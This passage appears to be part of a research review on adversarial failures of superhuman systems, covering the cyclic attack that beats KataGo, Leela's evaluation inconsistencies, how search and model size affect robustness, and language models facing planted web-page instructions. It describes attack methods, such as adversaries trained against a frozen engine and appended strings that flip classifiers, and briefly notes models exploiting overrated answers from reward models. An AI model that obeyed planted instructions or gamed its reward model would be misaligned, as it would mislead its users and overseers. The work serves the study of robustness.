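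The 2026 networks should defend better than the engine Tseng and colleagues built, which had much less training and no ring positions added to its self-play. But stronger play and added ring positions did not protect the May 2024 network from a new adversary, and a transformer can have the same weakness. Nobody seems to have published an attack on the 2026 networks, successful or not. The code for training an adversary is public, so other researchers could attempt one.

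## Does more search remove the failures?

With unlimited search, an engine would follow every line to the end of the game and play perfectly, with nothing left to estimate. This is true even with a bad policy network, because the PUCT rule gives an unvisited move a bonus that grows with the square root of the total number of visits, so the search eventually examines every move. No computer can search chess or Go that far, so the practical question is how quickly the failures disappear with the amount of search that people can actually run.

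### Leela from 1 to 3,200 nodes

Fluri and colleagues ran their check on recommended moves using positions from human games, at seven search sizes starting at one node, which means no search. The table shows how often Leela's score changed by more than each threshold after it played its own recommended move.

| Nodes | > 0.05 | > 0.1 | > 0.25 | > 0.5 | > 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 32.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
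| 100 | 31.5% | 7.7% | 0.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| 200 | 26.8% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 800 | 12.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% | <0.01% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 1.0% | 0.06% | <0.01% | 0% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.5% | 0.03% | <0.01% | 0% |

The first 100 nodes remove more than 95% of the gaps above 0.25. After that, progress is steady but slow. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the results with search lie close to a straight line, which means that the failure rate *f* follows a power law in the number of nodes *N*:

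f(N) ≈ C · N^(−s)

The rates at 100 and 3,200 nodes give an estimate of *s* for gaps above 0.25:

s = log(0.5/0.03) / log(3,200/100) ≈ 0.81

Doubling the search therefore removes a little over 40% of these failures, and removing 90% takes about 17 times as many nodes. For gaps above 0.05, *s* is only about 0.46, and removing 90% would take almost 160 times as many. Some of the small gaps come from how the search averages its scores rather than from mistakes, which may partly explain why small gaps disappear more slowly.

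If the line stayed straight up to a million nodes, a gap above 0.25 would appear in about one position in 350,000. This is a very rough guess, because rounding in the table alone allows anything from one in 200,000 to one in 670,000, and the extrapolation goes 300-fold beyond data that cover only a 32-fold range of search. A power law never reaches zero. Even an accurate extrapolation would apply only to similar positions from human games, and only to mistakes that make the two scores disagree.

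### Failures that fade more slowly

Extra search reduced failures proportionally less for rotated and reflected boards than for recommended moves. In random positions without pawns, the rate of evaluation gaps above 0.25 fell from 0.6% at 400 nodes to 0.4% at 1,600. Over the same range, the rate for recommended moves fell from 0.2% to 0.06%.

Using a genetic algorithm to look for large gaps more than offset this gain. At 1,600 nodes, between 0.9% and 1.2% of the boards it examined had gaps above 0.25, a higher share than random sampling found at 400 nodes.

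Stockfish's older handwritten evaluation was more consistent than the neural network when it searched far more nodes. Fluri and colleagues then cut its search from 4.1 million nodes to the network's 81,000, which shrank its lead on one test and reversed it on another. Evaluation gaps above 0.25 after a recommended move rose from 1.6% to 4.4%, compared with 5.1% for the network. On rotated and reflected boards, such gaps rose from 1.2% to 12.4%, compared with 3.6% for the network.

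Searching fifty times as many nodes cut the failures to about a third for recommended moves and about a tenth for rotated boards. The paper doesn't report results for the neural network at 4.1 million nodes, so it is unclear whether the network would improve as much from the extra search.

### The cyclic attack at ten million visits

Wang and colleagues estimate that searching with 512 visits per move makes KataGo about 1,760 Elo points stronger in ordinary play than it is without search. Yet the cyclic adversary, which won every game against KataGo without search, still won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million.

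The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 69% to 91% at one million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million. The difference between these two rates may be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% almost certainly isn't.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists eight sample games in which KataGo used ten million visits per move. The adversary won six of them, by margins of 89.5 to 167.5 points. This much search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so KataGo would need more than six days to play even the shortest game, which lasted 306 moves.

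The researchers ran up to 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish these games in a reasonable time. Parallel search makes an engine somewhat weaker for the same number of visits, so KataGo might do better with ten million visits on a single thread.

Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to ten million visits cut the adversary's Elo lead from about 620 points to about 160, or roughly 40 points per doubling. Figures that Wang and colleagues use imply that an earlier network gained about 150 points per doubling against other versions of KataGo, at smaller search sizes. The comparison is rough, but extra search seems to help KataGo much less against this adversary than in ordinary play.

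### Better judgement or fewer rings

KataGo might lose less often with more search only because it builds fewer rings, so a lower win rate for the adversary doesn't prove that KataGo judges rings better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, however bad they are at recognizing them. More search also makes the adversary's predictions less accurate, because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search.

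Bad predictions explain a good part of the adversary's losses. It lost nine of its 50 games at one million visits, and in five of them it had trapped a ring and then let it escape. The researchers reran those five positions with the adversary simulating KataGo's search as well. It found the winning move in two of them with 10 simulated visits, and in all five with 100,000. If it had gone on to win those games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. KataGo had built a ring in at least five of the nine lost games, which also limits how many of the losses avoidance can explain.

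To test judgement separately, the team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. KataGo then searched these positions again with more visits. The ring was already on the board, so KataGo could no longer do better by avoiding it. Some moves were inconclusive, usually threats that only postponed the decision. The last column covers another six positions, chosen because the trap closed only three moves later.

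| Visits | Correct (of 10) | Inconclusive | Wrong | Correct in short traps (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

KataGo still fell for the remaining short trap at one million visits but not at 2.5 million. So more search improves KataGo's judgement of rings, at least in a small set of positions that the expert picked for having clearly right and wrong moves.

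All of these positions came from games against an older version of the adversary, which had trained against searches of at most 256 visits. Positions from the final version's games were harder for KataGo. The researchers took five from games the final version had won against KataGo at one million visits, again at KataGo's last chance to win. They gave KataGo one billion visits for each, which they estimated was about a hundred times the search used in typical computer tournaments. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

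### Why later traps survive

Search corrects a mistake when the punishment is only a few moves away and the policy network suggests the moves that lead there. The pass attack was an easy case. Wang and colleagues found that it stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits. A cruder program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but 4 visits were enough to stop it.

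In the cyclic attack, the value network scores the ring as safe until shortly before the capture. Almost every line that stops earlier therefore returns a winning score, which keeps the average high, so the search tends to stay on its top move. KataGo also gives each unvisited move an initial score slightly below the current average, and lowers it further as the moves already searched account for more of the policy's probability. The search may not try the move that would save the ring until the top move's score falls.

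A simple model shows why more visits help so little. Suppose that at each move, a tenth of the visits follow the line that ends in the capture. Then one visit in 10^k gets *k* moves along it, so ten times as much search reaches only one move further. A search of 1,600 visits reaches a capture about three moves away, ten million visits reach seven, and a billion reach nine. Real searches are less uniform, because they send more visits down a line once it starts to change the scores, but some visits must first get far enough along the line to reveal the loss.

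This is the [horizon effect](#) in a different kind of search, and here the opponent has trained to exploit it.

In the final stages of its training, the adversary played against searches of up to 131,072 visits, so it had to learn traps that such searches miss. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by the older adversary against smaller searches with 25 wins by the final one against searches of ten million visits, counting the moves from KataGo's last chance to win until the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves in the first group and 8.4 in the second, a difference that would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time. The capture came after three moves in six of the first group's games, but took at least five in every game of the second.

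Some of this difference may come from a selection effect rather than from what the adversary learned. Only the adversary's wins are counted, and a search of ten million visits would probably have defeated the shortest traps. The researchers consider this effect minor because the adversary won most of its games. But removing the six three-move traps from the first group would raise its average to 7.4, closing half of the difference.

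### Defended networks with larger searches

KataGo's later networks had trained on rings, so extra search might help them more. The table shows how often each engine lost to the adversary trained against it.

| Engine | At 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (undefended) | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
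| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Search helped every engine, and the defended ones lost less often at 65,536 or 100,000 visits than the undefended one did at ten million. But these rates depend on the attacker as well as the engine. At 65,536 visits, the adversary trained against the May 2024 network beat the December 2023 network in 35% of games, while the adversary trained against the December 2023 network beat it in only 27%. The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games, against an adversary whose training the researchers had stopped because of a deadline.

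Tseng and colleagues propose a way to judge how well an engine uses extra search. They increase its visits and compare how quickly its results improve against an adversary with how quickly they improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. All the defended engines needed more search to beat their strongest adversaries than to beat such a copy.

Other attacks weakened quickly with more search. The two new adversaries trained against the nine-round engine won most games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096, and one of them could not win at 8,192. The ninth adversary, however, still won 42% at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against this engine with no more than 512. Testing with only the two new adversaries would therefore have made the engine seem safe with a moderate search.

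Tseng and colleagues could not predict which attacks would survive larger searches. More training and a better starting point may help, but some of their own adversaries were exceptions. An adversary that makes little progress during training may still find a successful attack later. The original cyclic adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against large searches.

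## What the failures suggest about other superhuman systems

KataGo outplays every human in normal games, yet it loses to an adversary that novices can beat. High average performance therefore doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance. Other superhuman systems may also fail on inputs that ordinary testing misses, though evidence from two board games can't prove that any of them do.

People who draw lessons from the Go results often fail to separate three claims: that failures exist, that they are easy to find, and that they matter in practice. A failure can go unnoticed for years, and even one that takes five minutes to find may never cause harm.

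### How much a clean test can rule out

Let F be the set of inputs on which a system fails, and D(x) the probability that input *x* comes up in ordinary use. The average failure rate is

P_D(F) = the sum of D(x) over all *x* in F

Inputs that never come up in ordinary use don't affect a system's average performance in that use, however badly the system handles them, but its worst-case performance depends on them too.

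With 400 nodes, Leela's score changed by more than 0.5 after its own recommended move in 0.03% of positions. Someone who tests 10,000 independent positions will meet at least one such failure with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 95%

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the tester can rule out only failure rates above about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that handles ten million cases a day would fail about 3,000 times a day.

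The 95% figure assumes that the positions are sampled independently. Positions from the same game resemble each other, and if 10,000 of them have only as much variety as 500 independent ones, the chance of encountering a failure drops to 14%. The tester also has to recognise the failure, and a consistency check doesn't always reveal it.

An opponent doesn't draw at random. Let A(x) be the probability that the opponent produces input *x*, and let R be the largest value of A(x)/D(x) among the failures. Then

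P_A(F) ≤ R · P_D(F)

Suppose a system fails in 0.03% of cases when tested on ordinary use. An opponent who can make each failure at most twice as common can raise that rate to at most 0.06%, but one who can make failures 1,000 times as common could raise it to 30%. If the opponent can produce inputs that never occur in ordinary use, the test puts no limit on the failure rate. David Wu estimates that the rings that fool KataGo occur in less than one natural game in a thousand, but the cyclic adversary won 97% of its games by creating them.

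### Why Go should have been an easy case

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an unusually good place to build a system that resists attack. Go engines surpass people by a much wider margin than the image classifiers and language models of 2024 did. An attacker can only make legal moves. No opponent can exploit perfect play, so strength and resistance don't conflict in principle. The defenders also knew which attack to expect, and people can explain the defence to a novice. All three kinds of repair still failed against newly trained adversaries, which suggests the problem will be at least as hard in less favourable settings.

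The argument leaves out some ways in which Go helps the attacker. An adversary has more than a hundred moves to steer the game, and the loss of one large group can decide it. An attacker has much less opportunity to steer a system that labels single images. KataGo also has to move on every turn, while other systems could decline to answer or refer a strange case to a person.

Other systems may learn from more varied data than self-play provides. Language models, for example, learn from text by many people. But variety may not be enough to prevent similar blind spots, because a Go network trained only on human games also misjudged rings of stones.

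The attackers also had unusual access. Their million training games, with hundreds of simulated moves per turn, required billions of queries to a copy of KataGo that never changed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can limit queries and change the model when someone finds a fault. Tseng and colleagues suggest a similar defence for Go, in which the engine keeps learning while the adversary does. But an attacker may need such access only to a similar system, since humans used the attack found on KataGo to beat FineArt, a closed engine.

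Two further differences are that some systems reason at length before answering, and that some produce answers a separate program can check.

### Language models on rotated chessboards

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated some of the symmetry checks on six large language models. The models received each chess position as a line of text listing the pieces row by row, and scored it in centipawns. The researchers counted two equivalent positions as consistent if their scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight.

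All six models failed when the researchers rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, scoring 10.6% of the 500 pairs of original and rotated boards consistently, and DeepSeek Chat managed 1.6%. Many of the failures began with misreading the board. Across the six models, 1,367 rotated positions got no score, compared with 355 of the originals. In 1,324 of those cases the model called the position illegal, and in 818 the reason it gave was that one side had more than one king, although every board had exactly one king of each colour.

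A left-right reflection, which keeps each piece on its row, caused far fewer failures than the rotation. DeepSeek Chat was consistent on 76.0% of reflected pairs and GPT-5.1 on 73.2%. The researchers suggest that the models depend on how game records usually look. The rotation put White's king on one of the two rows farthest from White's side in 444 of the 500 positions, which is rare in real games.

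The table leaves out rotation. "Average gap" covers colour swaps, reflections, plain-language descriptions of the board, and pairs of positions one move apart. For those pairs, it compares the change in the model's score with the change in Stockfish's.

| Model | Average error against Stockfish (centipawns) | Average gap (centipawns) | Illegal positions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 79.2% |
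| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 55.6% |

None of these models evaluated chess positions at a superhuman level, since their scores differed from Stockfish's by three to seven pawns on average. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about hidden faults in an otherwise excellent system. The more accurate models were also more consistent, which suggests that some inconsistencies fade as skill improves. The exception is rotation, where the two most accurate models failed like the rest.

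The study has other limits. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, and all six date from 2025. The researchers made the original boards by playing random moves and then removing the pawns, so the positions were already strange before rotation. In 223 pairs, the original had castling rights that the rotated board lacked, although Stockfish scored the two almost equally.

The averages leave out many of the failures. DeepSeek Chat's average gap on rotated boards was 997 centipawns, but that covers only 32 of the 500 pairs. In the others, it left a position unscored or claimed a forced mate. GPT-5.1's average gap was 2,531 centipawns, but it gave ordinary scores to 366 pairs, so its average includes more of its failures.

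### Whether larger models are harder to fool

If larger models resisted attacks better, the problem might shrink as systems grow. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mainly on text classifiers with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Tom Tseng and Adam Gleave worked on both this paper and the Go attacks. The main attack appends a short string to a text and adjusts the string until the model changes its answer.

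The effect of model size depended on the task. For film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam detection, a model with more than fifty times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

On several tasks, training on attacked texts cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. The larger models kept most of this protection when the researchers moved the string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, but no model resisted reliably when the string was at the beginning. KataGo's repairs failed similarly when the rings changed shape.

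The study also compares what the two sides have to spend. Let D be the computation spent on defensive training and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. The measurements roughly follow

A ∝ D^k, with k < 1

If *k* were 0.5, for example, the defender would have to use four times as much compute to double the compute the attacker needs. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested. But the larger models started from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think defence could come to need less compute than attack if that trend continues.

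Later studies suggest that size helps most when nobody has optimised the input against the model:

- In image classifiers, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), ten times as many parameters lowered the error rate on altered images by about 13 percentage points. Most of the alterations were random noise, masks and changes of style.
- *FLUKE* (2025) rewrote school maths problems for three sizes of the Llama language model. Going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters reduced the effect of spelling changes from 10% to 2%, but the effect of added negations only from 22% to 18%.
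- *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) split the same text into unusual units before giving it to a model. On maths problems in several languages, the resulting loss fell from 21% to 16% between the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, although their scores on normal text were almost the same.

Model size has a less regular effect on resistance to deliberate attacks. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found no reliable relation between the two in search models until the researchers trained the models on attacks, after which resistance improved smoothly with size. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One kind of attack worked better the larger the model was, but the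 middle-sized model was generally the hardest to fool.

*GPT-Red* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. As a language model trained against an attacker that was also learning, its robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily. Held-out tests are weaker than training a new adversary against the finished model, and KataGo's repairs failed that stronger test.

### More time to reason

Reasoning before an answer is roughly a language model's equivalent of search. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models while varying how long the models reasoned. In one test, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a passage in which the attacker told it to answer 42. In another, it looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions.

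In many of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any training against the attacks. Extra search helped KataGo less against the cyclic adversary.

But the attackers made much less effort than those in Go. One of the main attacks stopped after 25 attempts per problem, while the Go adversary trained for a million games. In Go, too, search stopped the pass attack but not the cyclic attack, which was trained more thoroughly.

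Reasoning helped less when the rules were vague. Harmful requests were sometimes worded so that answering them didn't clearly break the policy the models were given, and thinking longer didn't remove that loophole. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning also protected several open models, but that robustness fell as reasoning grew longer when the intermediate steps were counted too.

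### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

People often explain an engine's strange mistakes by saying that its network only matches patterns, so a system that worked out consequences would not make them. Researchers can test this explanation on Leela's policy network because its inner workings are open to study.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues ran the network without search on 22,500 puzzles. The network has a separate set of activations for each square. The researchers made a near-copy of each puzzle in which a small change altered the best move. They then replaced one square's activations in the original puzzle with those from the near-copy and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move.

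Replacing a middle layer's activations on the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, had an average effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among unrelated squares, the largest effect was equivalent to a drop to about 37%.

The researchers also found a part of the network that carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of about 1.5 million connections to zero had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier could read the player's next move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

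Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to seven plies ahead, though the seventh was close to the limit. The network also seemed to represent alternative lines. When Cruz disrupted the squares that mattered to one line, the network often chose the other. The effects differed greatly between types of position, and in some types, the parts of the network that Jenner and colleagues had identified hardly mattered.

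These results apply to positions that favour look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

These measurements leave room to doubt that the network follows a general procedure, because a network that had memorised many patterns several moves long would also need to keep track of the squares where later pieces land. A general procedure should work in unfamiliar positions, whereas memorisation would require many examples of each type. The puzzles come from ordinary online games, so they can't clearly distinguish between these explanations.

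Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a different problem in Leela's network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they read off the move the network would choose after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. Some of these solutions were mates in two. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles, though somewhat weaker.

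In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

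A large enough search also recovers such solutions, so these are mainly errors of the network rather than the whole engine. They still weaken the idea that real reasoning would rule out strange mistakes. Whether the network calculates or uses long patterns, it can represent the right continuation and still output the wrong move because a rule of thumb that usually works overrides it.

### Proofs that a program can check

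A program that can check answers offers a different kind of protection, most clearly in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 unsolved problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them within a day because of a wrong sign, an error that a human reader can easily miss in an otherwise convincing argument.

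A proof checker would reject such a proof. The proof has to be written in a formal language, and the checker accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. A wrong sign normally produces a step that doesn't follow. Because the checker examines the proof itself, it doesn't matter how rare the mistake is or whether anyone has seen one like it. If a model gets 1% of its proofs wrong, the checker rejects them, leaving those problems without a proof.

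Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The larger limit is that most tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. Tablebases can check moves in chess endings, but nothing comparable exists for middlegames.

### Whether a failure is cheap to find and costly to miss

The easiest of the three claims to support is that failures exist, because any imperfect system has some. The effort needed to find them varies widely. Hu and colleagues needed 500 pairs of positions to expose the problem with rotated boards, while training the cyclic adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

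For a system that cost $100 million to train, that share would be $14 million, though the share could be different for another kind of system. Using a known attack can cost far less, as Kellin Pelrine's wins showed.

Whether a failure matters depends on where the inputs come from. Someone who reviews ordinary games with KataGo will rarely see a ring of stones that it misjudges, and few people ask a language model about a rotated chessboard. The risk is greater when the person who supplies the input gains from an error, as when someone plants instructions on a web page.

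Reward models face a similar risk without a human attacker. Training pushes a language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. A fault that almost never affects ordinary answers can then become common, because training reinforces the answers that trigger it.
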